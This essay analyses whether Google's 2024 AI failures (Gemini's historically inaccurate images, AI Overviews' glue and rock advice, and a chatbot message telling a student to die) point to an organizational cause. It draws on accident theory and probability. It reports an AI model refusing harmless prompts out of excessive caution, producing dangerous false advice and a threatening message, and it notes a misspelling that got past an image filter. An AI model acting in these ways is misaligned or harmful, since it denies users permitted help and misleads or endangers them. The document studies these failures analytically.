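# Inferring Organizational Causes from Clusters of Unlike AI Product Failures

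## Three Google failures and the question they raise

An organizational cause is a lasting feature of how an organization sets goals, schedules, staffs, tests or decides that makes failures more likely. Accident investigators have looked for such causes for decades, mainly in fields where failures kill people, such as spaceflight and nuclear power. Journalists, employees and critics now look for them in companies that build artificial intelligence, usually after one company's AI products have failed several times within a few months, in ways that have little to do with one another. They conclude that the company itself is at fault because it launches too early, tests too little or has bad habits.

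When one company's products fail in very different ways, the failures may share an organizational cause. But a company that launches many products to hundreds of millions of people will also have some unrelated failures through bad luck, and the two situations can look much the same from outside. Google's failures in 2024 are a good example. In February its chatbot, Gemini, produced pictures of Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi uniforms. In May its search engine recommended glue as a pizza ingredient and rocks as food. In November Gemini answered a student's homework question with a message telling him to die.

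### Images of people, February 2024

At the start of February, Google added a tool to its chatbot, then still called Bard, that generated images from typed descriptions. The images came from a separate model, Imagen 2, according to Google's *Bard’s latest updates*. Imagen 2 is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. In a companion post, *New and better ways to create images with Imagen 2*, Google reported "extensive adversarial testing and red teaming" (deliberate attempts by testers to provoke bad output) and guardrails against violent, offensive and sexually explicit pictures.

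Most of the pictures that caused the trouble were historically inaccurate. Users found that the tool drew the US Founding Fathers as people of color (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*), and critics, including Elon Musk, called the company "woke". One user asked for a "1943 German Solidier". According to Engadget's *Google pauses Gemini's ability to generate people after overcorrecting for diversity*, the misspelling was a trick to get past a filter that blocked Nazi images, and the results appeared to show Black, Asian and Indigenous soldiers. The most notorious picture therefore resulted from both a filter that a misspelling could defeat and the fault that Google later described. Google apologized on 21 February and suspended images of people the next day, according to the timeline in Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini temporarily halts AI-generated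 images of humans amid uproar* (2024).

Prabhakar Raghavan, a Google senior vice president, published the technical explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, on 23 February. Raghavan (2024) wrote that Google tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world, and someone who asks for a picture of football players may well want to see a range. The tuning made no exception for prompts where a range is plainly wrong, such as a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog" or for people in a particular historical setting. Raghavan also described a separate fault. Over time the model had become far more cautious than Google intended, and it refused some harmless prompts because it classed them as sensitive.

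This explanation fits the pictures well, but it is incomplete, and nobody outside Google can check it. "Tuning" might mean further training of a model or hidden instructions that rewrite the user's request, and Raghavan did not specify which. In his post, he also didn't say whether anyone had tried historical prompts before the launch. Perhaps nobody thought of the test, or perhaps somebody ran it, saw the soldiers, and could not get the launch postponed. The pictures would be the same in both cases, but the organizational causes would be different.

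Google restored Gemini's ability to generate images of people at the end of August with a newer model, Imagen 3, at first only for paying users and in English. Google's *New in Gemini* lists "improved evaluation sets, red-teaming exercises and clear product principles" among the changes. This is weak evidence that the earlier test sets fell short, since almost any company improves its tests after a public failure, whatever the cause.

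### Glue and rocks, May 2024

AI Overviews are short answers that Google's search engine writes and places above the usual links. Google began showing them to everyone in the United States in May 2024, after people had used them billions of times in an experimental program. In its launch post, *Generative AI in Search*, Google said it expected hundreds of millions of people to have access within the week.

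Odd answers turned up almost at once. One overview recommended mixing "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue" (quoted in Fortune, 2024) into pizza sauce to keep the cheese from sliding off. Another answered a question about how many rocks to eat each day by saying that geologists recommend at least one small one. Screenshots spread quickly and many were fake, but Google acknowledged both of these answers, and Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* independently confirmed that overviews were recommending that people eat rocks.

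The fullest technical account is Google's *AI Overviews*, a blog post published about two weeks after the launch. AI Overviews combine a customized Gemini model with Google's web ranking system, which finds relevant pages. The answer should contain only what the top results support, whereas an ordinary chatbot can answer from patterns it learned in training. Google said this design mostly prevents the model from making things up, and that errors usually arise because the system misreads the query, misreads the tone of a page, or finds very little good material.

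The rocks answer failed because of its source material. Practically nobody had searched for how many rocks to eat, and hardly any serious pages discuss it, which Google called a "data void". *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper, had covered the subject in 2021, and a geological software company had republished the piece on its website. The ranking system found one of the few pages that addressed the question, and the overview repeated the joke as fact, with a link. In a sense the safeguard worked, because a web page did support the answer.

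The glue advice had a different origin, although people nearly always mention the two together. Cheese sliding off pizza is an ordinary kitchen problem, and the answer apparently came from a ten-year-old Reddit comment, according to The A.V. Club's *Google’s AI really is that stupid, feeds people answers from The Onion*. Google counted it among cases where overviews had drawn on sarcastic or trolling forum posts. The system misjudged the tone and how far to trust a forum, so even this one "failure" covers at least two faults.

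Google wrote that before the launch it had tested with red-teaming, samples of typical user queries and trials on a share of live search traffic. A sample of typical queries will seldom include a question that nobody asks, so even honest and extensive testing could easily have missed the rocks answer. The pizza answer is harder to excuse on those grounds. Afterwards Google made more than a dozen technical changes, including better detection of nonsensical queries, limits on satire and some forum material, and restrictions on which searches trigger an overview. But Fortune reported on 12 June that the glue advice had persisted.

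Outsiders can check more of this account than of Raghavan's. The *Onion* headline exists, and Google cited its public search statistics for the claim that no one used to ask about rocks. The query samples and the red-team findings remain private.

### A message to a student, November 2024

Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan, was using Gemini for homework on the problems of aging adults, with his sister beside him. *Incident 845* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, dates the conversation to 13 November 2024. According to *Google Gemini sends threatening message to student*, Reddy first asked how older people earn money after retirement, and the hostile reply came after he asked Gemini to verify a fact. It called him "human" and "a burden on society", and ended "Please die. Please." In *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*,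 Reddy told CBS News that the reply scared him for more than a day.

Google told CBS News that large language models "can sometimes respond with non-sensical responses", that this response had violated its policies, and that the company had acted to prevent similar outputs. Google also said on X that the message appeared to be an "isolated incident specific to this conversation" and that the company was still investigating, according to Tom's Guide's *Gemini under fire after telling user to 'please die'*.

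Neither statement explains what went wrong. "Non-sensical" describes the output, and inaccurately, since the message frightened people because it made sense. "Isolated" is a claim about frequency. Others guessed at the cause. Tom's Guide mentioned a misread input, a failure of the content filters and an anomaly in the training data. Some Reddit users suspected that Reddy had manipulated the chatbot into producing the message. Reddy denied it, and Google did not answer questions from CBS News about whether such manipulation was possible.

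Each of these guesses would imply something different about Google. A broken filter would raise questions about who maintained and tested it. A rare output that no feasible amount of testing would have found would raise hardly any questions about Google in particular. If a user had provoked the message, the question would be how well Google had tested the chatbot against manipulation. Google may have found the cause and kept it private, or may never have found it. Either way, no technical cause has been published, so an argument that reasons from faults to their origins can use only two of the three Google failures from 2024.

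### What the cases have in common

| | Images of people | AI Overviews | Hostile message |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Company** | Google | Google | Google |
| **Year** | 2024 | 2024 | 2024 |
| **Model family** | Imagen 2, inside the Gemini chatbot | Gemini, customized for Search | Gemini |
| **Product** | Image generator | Search summaries | Chatbot text |
| **Published fault** | Tuning for variety without exceptions; excessive caution | Scarce or joking sources; misread queries and pages | None |
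| **Harm** | False and offensive depictions; harmless requests declined | False and possibly dangerous advice | A threat to one user |

The model family is a weaker link than the shared name suggests. The Gemini chatbot runs on language models also called Gemini, as SiliconANGLE's *Google updates Gemini with new image generation model, custom Gem chatbots* (2024) explains, and AI Overviews used a related model, but the pictures came from Imagen 2. Raghavan also stressed that the Gemini app was "separate from Search". All the cases plainly share only the company and the year, which is why people suspect the company.

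### Proximate, organizational and common causes

A proximate cause is the technical fault or decision that directly produced one failure. For the pictures, it was tuning that made no exceptions, and for the answer about rocks, it was a system that treated a republished joke as a source. An organizational cause is whatever in the organization allowed such a fault to arise or reach the public.

The loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 is a standard illustration of the difference. Investigators quoted in CBS News' *NASA Vows To Fix Flaws* said the physical cause was a piece of insulating foam that breached the heat protection on the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) also lists organizational causes, including years of tight resources, schedule pressure, barriers to sharing safety information, and a habit of relying on past success instead of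 testing. The Board wrote that many investigations stop at "the widget that broke" and the person closest to it. The organization then repairs the widget, retrains the person, and believes it has solved the problem.

Google's published remedies were largely repairs of this kind. If something in the way Google launches products was at fault, limiting satire in search answers would not correct it for the next launch of an unrelated product. The repairs cannot show whether Google's launch process was at fault.

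*Learning From NASA Mishaps*, a set of training slides, says that underlying causes that nobody removes may go on to produce mishaps "in the same or related areas". If so, one organizational weakness could cause several failures that do not resemble each other. But that reasoning starts from a known cause and predicts its effects. Someone who reads about Google in the news sees only the effects and must infer the cause, without the interviews and internal briefings that the Columbia investigators had.

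From here on, a cluster means several failures close in time that an observer groups because they come from one organization. The failures are unlike if they differ in product, technical fault and kind of harm, as Google's did, as far as anyone can tell without knowing the technical fault in November. The term implies nothing about why the failures happened. Observers also tend not to notice that they are choosing which failures to group. CBS News followed its account of the hostile message with a reminder of the rocks answer, which makes a Google cluster. A few lines later, the article described a lawsuit over a chatbot from another company, Character.AI, and errors by OpenAI's ChatGPT. Grouped with those, the November message looks like one more failure of a technology that goes wrong wherever companies deploy it.

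A common cause is one condition that raised the chance of two or more of the failures in a cluster. It can be technical. Suppose, for illustration, that Gemini models were bad at judging tone, and that this weakness contributed to both the glue advice and the hostile message. An organizational cause, meanwhile, may affect only one failure. If only the Search team had a poor method of choosing test queries, that would help explain the advice to eat rocks but not the pictures. People who say that a cluster exposes "a problem at Google" usually mean a common cause within the organization, one that affected multiple teams and products.

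Three possible causes come up often. Release pressure is pressure to launch by a date, or before a rival, that cuts the time or authority available for checking. Tom's Guide offered a version of this explanation within days of the hostile message, citing critics who thought the industry's pace had come at the expense of thorough testing. An evaluation gap is a kind of use or failure that pre-release tests either did not cover or covered without affecting the launch decision. Safety culture is the shared habits and beliefs that determine how an organization weighs safety against its other goals. These causes can overlap, since release pressure may create an evaluation gap, and the safety culture may be why nobody resists the pressure.

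When does a cluster of unlike failures, together with whatever else outsiders can learn about a company, justify believing that one of these conditions made at least two of the failures more likely? The answer depends partly on how often such a cluster would appear at a company of the same size with none of these conditions.

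## Why unlike failures might share an organizational cause

A single organizational cause could explain the soldiers, the glue and the hostile message only if it could produce faults that look nothing alike. Sociologists and psychologists who study disasters have argued since the 1970s that organizations have weaknesses that can do this. Their theories give some support to the suspicion that Google had such a weakness, but one of them also implies that a well-run company can have a series of unlike accidents.

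### Accident theories

Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, writes that few people other than engineers studied the causes of technological disasters until the late 1970s. Barry Turner, a British sociologist, studied the organizations involved. In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), he compared the public inquiries into three disasters and found that in each one, trouble had built up unnoticed until some event set off the disaster. He called this period the incubation stage. People had held rigid beliefs about what was dangerous and ignored complaints from outsiders. Turner called such disasters failures of foresight.

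Turner later wrote that organizations coordinate people by persuading decision-makers that they "will all neglect the same kinds of consideration", a line that appears in the retrospective *Barry Turner*. Suppose nobody who approves launches at a company asks how a harmless request might go wrong. The image team and the search team then share a blind spot, but different faults get through because their products differ.

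The psychologist James Reason used the term "latent conditions" for weaknesses in an organization that do no harm until something local sets them off. An understaffed review team would be one example. It causes no characteristic kind of failure, because what gets past the reviewers depends on what reaches them. Reason, writing about Turner's work, described disasters as "immensely diverse in their surface details" although they develop through similar stages.

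This reasoning carries over to chatbots only in part. Turner thought large disasters were very unlikely to result from random events alone, because they need time, resources and organization. A wrong search answer needs much less, so Turner's reason for ruling out chance does not apply to small failures, even if the rest of the theory does.

Diane Vaughan, another sociologist, studied the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after a launch in freezing weather. On earlier flights, engineers had seen damage to the O-rings, the rubber seals in the boosters. They added putty as an extra sealant, and because the shuttle kept returning, NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually come to treat a breach of their own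 safety rules as normal when nothing terrible follows.

NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) applies Vaughan's term "normalization of deviance" to Columbia as well as Challenger, since NASA had grown used to foam hitting the shuttle. Challenger's rubber seal and Columbia's foam have no technical fault in common, so the shuttle program is a good example of unlike failures with one organizational cause. However, the comparison relies on a chapter of the Columbia report that Vaughan mostly wrote, so it is weaker evidence than if two groups of investigators had separately reached the same diagnosis.

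The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a reason to expect unlike accidents even where nobody has done badly. In his theory of normal accidents, as Downer explains it, the danger comes from systems being both complex and tightly coupled. A complex system has many parts that affect one another in unexpected ways, and a tightly coupled one reacts so quickly and automatically that people have little chance to step in. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a blocked filter, closed backup valves, a warning light hidden behind a tag and a faulty relief valve together led to a partial meltdown. None of these was remarkable by itself. With enough parts, some such combination becomes almost inevitable, and the same one will rarely occur twice.

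A company that runs systems like this will have accidents that do not resemble each other. If Perrow is right, this could happen without any organizational weakness, though critics of Google may take the lack of resemblance as a sign of something deeper. AI Overviews fits the description fairly well. An answer passes from the ranking system to the model to the user with no person in between, and the advice to eat rocks required a joke, a republished page, a shortage of other pages and a model that kept to its source. But Perrow did not think most accidents were of this type, and he excluded Challenger and Chernobyl from it.

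Downer adds another kind of accident that good management would not have prevented. In 1988 an eighteen-foot strip of fuselage tore off a Boeing 737 in flight, and a flight attendant died. The designers had divided the aircraft's skin into small panels to contain any tear, and the aircraft could survive a crack of up to 40 inches. Extensive laboratory experiments and decades of flying had convinced engineers that no crack could grow from invisible to that length between inspections, but a row of tiny cracks could suddenly join up. Downer calls this an epistemic accident because it came from a false but well-founded belief. He expects more of them in highly innovative systems, which surely include chatbots. If so, one cannot infer much about a team merely from its tests having missed something.

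### Improbable coincidences

Philosophers have studied a more general version of the problem. San Pedro, in *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices and the Principle of the Common Cause*, quotes Hans Reichenbach's statement of it: "If an improbable coincidence has occurred, there must exist a common cause."

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) states the principle exactly. Two events A and B are positively correlated if P(A and B) is greater than P(A) × P(B), meaning they occur together more often than they would if they were unrelated. Reichenbach held that when A and B are correlated and neither causes the other, some earlier event C causes both. C must make each of them more likely, and once we know whether C happened, learning whether A happened must give no further information about B.

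Reichenbach's own example was a traveling theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady usually eat at the same restaurant. Suppose the food is tainted on one evening in ten, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 if it is tainted and 0.1 if it is not. Both are then ill on 7.3% of evenings, compared with 2.9% if their illnesses were unrelated. When both are ill, the probability that the food was tainted is 0.064/0.073, or about 88%, and the other 12% of the time they fell ill separately.

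The principle concerns correlations, which people can observe only over many evenings, so it cannot establish that a common cause was at work on one particular evening. The 88% came entirely from how often the restaurant serves bad food and how often the actors are ill anyway. Google's 2024 is more like a single evening, and the observer does not know those rates.

Elliott Sober attacked the principle in *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices, and the Principle of the Common Cause* (2001), the paper San Pedro was responding to. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in Britain have both risen over time. In Sober's illustrative figures for eight years, both are above average in the same four years. Unrelated events with those frequencies would be expected to coincide in only two of the eight years, yet nobody supposes that sea levels and bread prices have a common cause.

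Kevin Hoover replies that an association in a sample is not yet a correlation between probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly argues that each year's sea level depends on the last, so the years are not independent draws from a stable distribution. But actors' illnesses also last from one day to the next, so excluding every series of this kind would exclude many of the principle's standard examples.

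Failures of different AI products can increase together without a shared organizational cause. As more people use AI products, failures of image generators and search summaries will both become more frequent, even if the teams that build them have never met. Failures at two rival companies will rise together for the same reason.

San Pedro also reports a theorem by Hofer-Szabó and colleagues that, for any finite set of correlations, one can enlarge the mathematical description until it includes events that formally meet Reichenbach's conditions for a common cause. So a critic who says only that "something at Google" caused the failures has said very little. The critic needs to name the organizational condition and say what else people should find if it caused the failures.

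### Release pressure, evaluation gaps and culture

Release pressure could produce unlike failures in different products. When managers fix a launch date and development takes longer than planned, teams make up the time by skipping checks that the product can launch without. Each team skips the checks that seem least necessary for its own product. An image team might skip tests of historical prompts while a search team skips tests of rare queries, so different faults get through. If this happened, the records should contain tests that a team planned and then cut. Failures should also be most common after the launches with the least time to spare, and launches delayed a few weeks for unrelated reasons should have had fewer.

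An evaluation gap can exist even when launches are not rushed. Suppose a company has a standard way of choosing tests, such as sampling typical requests and asking testers to attack the system. If this method misses a category of failure, every team that uses it will miss the same category. More time would not help much, because the teams would run more tests of the same kinds. Unhurried launches should therefore fail about as often as rushed ones, and the failures of different products should fall into the category that all the test plans left out.

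Someone who invents a category after seeing a set of failures can always make it fit them. Several of Google's failures, for example, followed ordinary requests, such as for a picture of the Founding Fathers or help with pizza or homework. Google reported red-teaming both the image tool and AI Overviews, so perhaps it focused too much on hostile users and too little on everyone else. But it also tested AI Overviews on typical queries, which weakens that explanation.

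If a team ran the right test and the result did not affect the launch, the company's files should contain the finding, dated before the launch.

Vaughan argued that an organization's culture comes to accept worse faults gradually. People notice a minor fault, find a reason to tolerate it, launch without disaster, and tolerate something slightly worse next time. Managers who approve several products can apply the same standard to each, and so tolerate odd pictures from one and odd search answers from another. This process is different from haste. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary of Vaughan's book, reports that Vaughan identified two causes besides the pressure to meet a launch schedule. Knowledge was scattered among groups that did not share it, and people explained away or dismissed test results they did not want.

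If culture was the cause, somebody must have seen a warning, because people cannot get used to a fault that nobody has noticed. The reasons people gave for accepting faults should also have become weaker over time. The habit of accepting them should persist even with a relaxed schedule and better tests, since neither would change how people respond to bad results.

### Rival explanations

An observer who suspects the organization also has to consider four other explanations:

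- The failures may have come close together by chance. How often one should expect that is a matter of calculation.
- The products may share a model or training data. The failures should then follow the model across company boundaries, into products that other companies have built on it. At Google this could hardly explain the pictures, which came from a different model.
- The company may simply have greater exposure, meaning more launches, users or queries in which something could go wrong. Suppose that one answer in ten million is outrageous. A product that gives a million answers will probably never produce one, and a product that gives a billion will produce about a hundred, with exactly the same quality of testing.
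- The press may be paying more attention. After one notorious failure, reporters and users look for the next, and an answer that nobody would have mentioned in January becomes news in June. In that case published stories should multiply while the rate of complaints in the company's own logs stays flat.

Several of these explanations can be true at once, along with an organizational one. Exposure is also partly a choice, since Google decided how quickly to offer AI Overviews to hundreds of millions of people. But to show that Google was careless, a critic needs direct evidence of carelessness or a higher rate of failure, not just a larger number of failures.

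### Two causes that are easy to find

When a failure reaches users, either the tests missed it or the company launched despite finding it, so there is an evaluation gap in both cases. An investigator who looks for evaluation gaps behind public failures will therefore find one nearly every time, at careful and careless companies alike. It would be more informative to learn that the same gap let several failures through, or that a competitor had tested for the problem and caught it.

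Release pressure is easy to find because most companies that build AI are in a hurry most of the time. If Google's teams worked under the same pressure throughout 2024, that pressure cannot explain why one launch failed and another went well. It may still have raised the company's overall failure rate, but showing that would require a comparison with a period or a company with less pressure.

The likelihood ratio measures how strong such findings are as evidence. It is how many times more probable the findings are if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Multiplying the prior odds on the hypothesis by this ratio gives the updated odds. According to San Pedro, Sober also preferred to compare likelihoods rather than rely on Reichenbach's principle.

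This example starts with even odds that a company's teams share a weakness in testing that made the failures more likely. All the probabilities in the table are invented.

| Finding | Probability with a shared weakness | Probability without | Likelihood ratio | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No test covered this case", for one failure | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.12 | 53% |
| The same finding for each of three failures | 0.86 | 0.61 | 1.40 | 58% |
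| A document showing that testers asked for a delay and managers refused | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8 | 89% |

Three failures that nobody had tested for barely change the odds of a shared weakness, even though they look like a pattern, because such findings are nearly as common where no shared weakness exists. It would take nineteen of them to change the odds as much as the one document does.

The second row also assumes that the three findings are independent once one knows whether the shared weakness exists, which is the requirement Reichenbach placed on C. Multiplying the ratios is valid only under this assumption, which could easily be false in practice. If one communications team wrote all three accounts and always says that no test covered the case, the second and third accounts add no evidence, and the probability stays at 53%.

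A ratio of 8 for the document is reasonable only if the refusal reflected how the company generally treats its testers. If it concerned a single launch, it would be good evidence of pressure on that launch but much weaker evidence about the others. The result also depends on the starting odds. Someone who initially thought a shared weakness only 10% likely would end at 47%.

The absence of such a document is only weak evidence for an outsider. If only one in ten of these documents ever becomes public, the two probabilities of seeing one are 0.04 and 0.005. A document that surfaces still has a likelihood ratio of 8, but if none surfaces, a 50% probability falls only to 49%.

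### Disaster theory applied to AI developers

Some researchers have carried the accident theories over to AI companies directly. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, drew on Challenger, Three Mile Island and the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019. They describe four mechanisms and argue that all of them are visible in AI development today:

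- Production pressure shifts the burden of proof onto whoever wants to delay. In AI the pressure comes from competition between companies and between the United States and China.
- Past success gives false assurance. Developers treat good benchmark scores and uneventful releases as evidence that the next release will be safe.
- Structural secrecy, Vaughan's term, means that divisions and hierarchies keep safety information from the people who could act on it. The concerns of safety researchers may never reach those who decide on a launch.
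- Independent oversight erodes. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis that the US aviation regulator nominally oversaw, and AI companies write and enforce many of their own safety rules.

Barkett and colleagues also argue that an organization can complete every safety procedure and still drift toward failure. If they are right, Google's reports of extensive red-teaming are weak evidence that its launch process was sound. But the argument is hard to test in this form, because it is consistent with both skipped and completed procedures.

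*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), whose second author works at Google Research, draws six "unlearned lessons" from a wider set of disasters. Organizations perceive risk poorly, reward growth over safety, work in a permanent rush, discourage bad news, assume that safe components make a safe system, and push responsibility onto operators and users. The paper lists symptoms of each in AI, such as "betas shipped as infrastructure" for rush.

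Their example of discouraged bad news is Silicon Valley Bank. A stress test by the bank's risk department showed that rising interest rates would hurt its bonds. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model, and about two and a half years later it collapsed. Finding something similar at an AI company, such as a failed safety test followed by an easier one, would be much better evidence of a bad culture than a list of public failures.

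Kroll and colleagues also criticize the "Swiss cheese" model, usually associated with Reason, in which an accident happens when holes in several layers of defense line up. They object that it treats failure as random, when risk depends on how the whole system is put together. If the same overworked group writes the tests, reviews the results and maintains the filters for several products, the holes will line up more often than chance would suggest, and failures will cluster across those products.

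They also warn that nobody can install a safety culture the way they would install an operating system. Culture may also vary within one company. They describe how large technology platforms keep their services running by agreeing in advance on how much failure is tolerable and accepting delayed launches when a service exceeds the limit. A company could be strict about outages in this way and still be casual about what its chatbot tells people.

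Neither paper can show how often these conditions lead to failure. Barkett and colleagues chose three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and concede that the cases show how the dynamics operate, "not how often they end in failure". The disasters behind the six lessons have the same limitation. In a 1994 passage reprinted in *Barry Turner*, Perrow complained that accident investigations examine only the systems that failed and leave out similar ones that did not. If most companies in a fast-moving industry are rushed, secretive and inclined to favor good news, those traits hardly distinguish a company whose products have failed.

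The USS Scorpion is the closest either paper comes to a comparison. Kroll and colleagues write that it is the only submarine under the US Navy's hull-safety program to have been lost in an accident, and that the Navy had cut safety work from its overhaul to return it to service sooner. This is suggestive, but they do not say how many other submarines had shortened overhauls and returned safely. Studies in other industries that compare successes with failures can provide better evidence.

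Barkett and colleagues accept that "consistency is not proof". Safety researchers have left AI companies and the companies have revised their safety policies, but this could reflect either the normalization of deviance or learning under difficult conditions. Barkett and colleagues propose to distinguish the two by following the revisions over time. A company that is learning should change its rules in response to new safety information, while one that is normalizing deviance should loosen them when a competitor makes a move. The same test would suit Google's standards for approving launches, but it would require dated internal versions of those standards.

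## Whether a run of failures is more than chance

A run of failures needs an organizational explanation only if it is longer than ordinary bad luck would produce at a company of that size. To estimate that length, an observer has to decide what counts as a failure, which months to include, how many launches or queries could have gone wrong, and which companies to search. The observer has to make these decisions before counting, because each one can change the count. "Google had three AI failures in 2024" meets almost none of these conditions. Nobody defined a failure first, people picked the year because the failures were in it, and the sentence omits the number of opportunities for failure and the records of other companies.

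### What counts as one incident

The AI Incident Database, which lists the November message as Incident 845, includes near misses. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played an important part. In a near harm, something outside the system prevented the damage. For example, the database can list a case where a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not one where the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down.

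The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, counts an event as an incident only if it caused actual harm. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) uses "hazard" for an event that could plausibly have led to harm, including near misses. The robot that a worker stopped in time is therefore a hazard in the OECD's system and an incident in the other. The boundary is also hard to apply. Coders for the AI Incident Database classified an early set of 100 incidents and marked 41 as harm and 15 as near misses, but could not tell for the other 44.

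Under these rules, a strict counter might find only one incident among the three Google failures that newspapers reported. The hostile message frightened the person who read it, and both definitions include psychological harm. The published accounts mention nobody who ate rocks on Google's advice, and Atherton and McGregor say a wrong answer that no one relies on is usually a product error. For the OECD it would be a hazard at most. The pictures might count, since Perset and Aranda include hate speech and misinformation among violations of rights, but somebody would have to decide that a picture of a Black soldier in a Nazi uniform was one or the other.

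Repeated failures are also hard to count. The AI Incident Database files a second article about an event, or a later lawsuit over it, under the existing incident number. A new event with the same system and substantially similar causes and harms is a "variant". The OECD allows a "series of events" to be a single incident, and its monitor uses software to group news stories that seem to be about the same event. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to be grouped as a separate event, so a scandal that newspapers revisit for a month could be counted as several. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as an unsolved problem whether a recurring failure is one incident or many.

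A single record can also cover many harms. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for cases where chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching records for 2024 and twelve for 2025. But some of the twelve described whole groups of users, and the estimated number of harms in 2025 was between 10,014 and 110,025.

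### Which companies people search

Both collections depend heavily on journalists. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, warn that such data typically reflect how people report incidents more than how often incidents occur. Even the number of articles attached to an incident is a poor measure of the attention it received, because it depends on the people who submit them. One submitter told them that they stopped when new articles added nothing interesting or when they ran out of time.

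Companies do little to fill the gap. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and found that the companies involved report fewer than 2% of incidents themselves. They open with two incidents from November 2024 involving Alphabet, Google's parent company. The first is the message to the student, and the second is a change to Google's search algorithms that cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80% and threatened their revenue. The second may well have done more damage, but an American who assembled a Google cluster from memory would probably include only the first.

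Famous companies are easier to remember and write about. Atherton and McGregor expect the database to overrepresent prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting. They add that a company may have a high count simply because it offers a broad range of products. Google was a responsible party in 19 of the 100 incidents in the early coding. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) lists it as a deployer in 28 incidents, or 4% of the total, behind Tesla and Facebook. The two counts cover different sets of incidents and use different labels, so the drop from 19% to 4% doesn't necessarily mean that Google became safer.

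Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count mixes how readily people report incidents, how much they use the systems, and how often use leads to harm. Only the last has much bearing on whether a company is careless. To separate them, an analyst should begin with a question that specifies the subjects, the opportunity for harm, the harmful event and the period. For example, how many of the AI Overviews displayed on searches in the United States in May 2024 recommended swallowing something inedible? Google might be able to answer that, but nobody else could. Mengesha and colleagues advise abstaining when plausible estimates span more than a factor of 100, and an outsider would have to abstain on most of Google's record for 2024.

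### Three failures in a year

Suppose, as an invented example, that a firm launches 12 AI products or features a year, and that each launch has a 10% chance of a failure that the press reports widely. The firm should expect 12 × 0.1 = 1.2 such failures a year. If the failures are independent, the yearly total approximately follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly k failures is λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!, where λ is the expected number.

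| Failures in the year | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 36% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 or more | 12% |

This firm will have three or more failures about one year in eight, without any change in how it works. (An exact calculation for 12 separate launches gives 11%.)

If the industry contains ten such firms, the chance that none of them has three or more failures in a given year is 0.88^10, or about 28%. The chance that at least one does is therefore about 72%, and over five years it is almost certain. Reporters will write about the firm it happens to, and they can truthfully say that its run had only a 12% chance, but that figure is right only for a firm named in advance.

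An observer who picks out a firm after its failures, then treats it as if someone had named it in advance, commits the Texas sharpshooter fallacy. The name comes from a story about a man who fires at the side of a barn and then paints a target around the tightest group of holes. With AI companies, an observer can make the same mistake by choosing the company, the twelve months or the meaning of "AI failure" after reading the news. Google's failures ran from February to November, within one calendar year. If they had come in August, November and the following May, an observer could have said "within a year" and sounded just as convincing.

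The example also measures exposure in launches, which suits only some of Google's failures. The image tool and AI Overviews both went wrong within weeks of a launch. The Gemini chatbot had been answering questions for months before it told Vidhay Reddy to die, so its exposure is better measured in conversations, a number Google has not published. The three failures therefore can't be combined into a single rate using either launches or conversations as the denominator.

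### Failures that are not independent

One failure can make the next more likely, or at least more visible. Suppose a firm has 12 launches a year, and each has a 10% chance of a widely reported failure until the first one happens. Reporters then watch the firm more closely, which raises the chance to 20% for every later launch that year. The firm would have three or more widely reported failures in about 28% of years instead of 11%, even though its products are no worse.

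Press coverage of the glue advice helped prolong the fault. *The 'Google bombing' 2000s trend is back* (Roytburg, 2024) reports that Google's search engine was still recommending glue in pizza weeks later, now citing a Business Insider article about the original fiasco. Recording this as a new failure would partly count the first one twice.

Conditions can also differ from year to year. If the firm still averages 1.2 failures a year, but expects 0.4 in good years and 2.0 in equally common bad years, three or more failures occur in about 17% of years. The yearly totals are overdispersed, meaning that they vary more than the Poisson distribution predicts. A Poisson total has a variance equal to its mean, here 1.2, while these totals have a variance of 1.84. Overdispersion across many years would be evidence that something was raising the chance of several failures at once.

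Showing that a run of failures is more than chance would not identify its cause. In this example, a year with three or more failures has a 98% chance of having been a bad year, which means only that the expected number of failures was 2.0. The arithmetic is the same whether managers cut testing that year or the firm launched more products, gained a lot of users, bought a faulty model from a supplier or attracted more reporters.

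Yearly totals alone cannot distinguish a firm whose failure rate varies from one whose failures cause more failures, because both processes can produce the same negative binomial distribution of totals. An investigator would need other information, such as launch records and the dates of complaints. A single year's total, such as Google's for 2024, cannot reveal overdispersion, because one number has no spread.

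### How often AI Overviews go wrong

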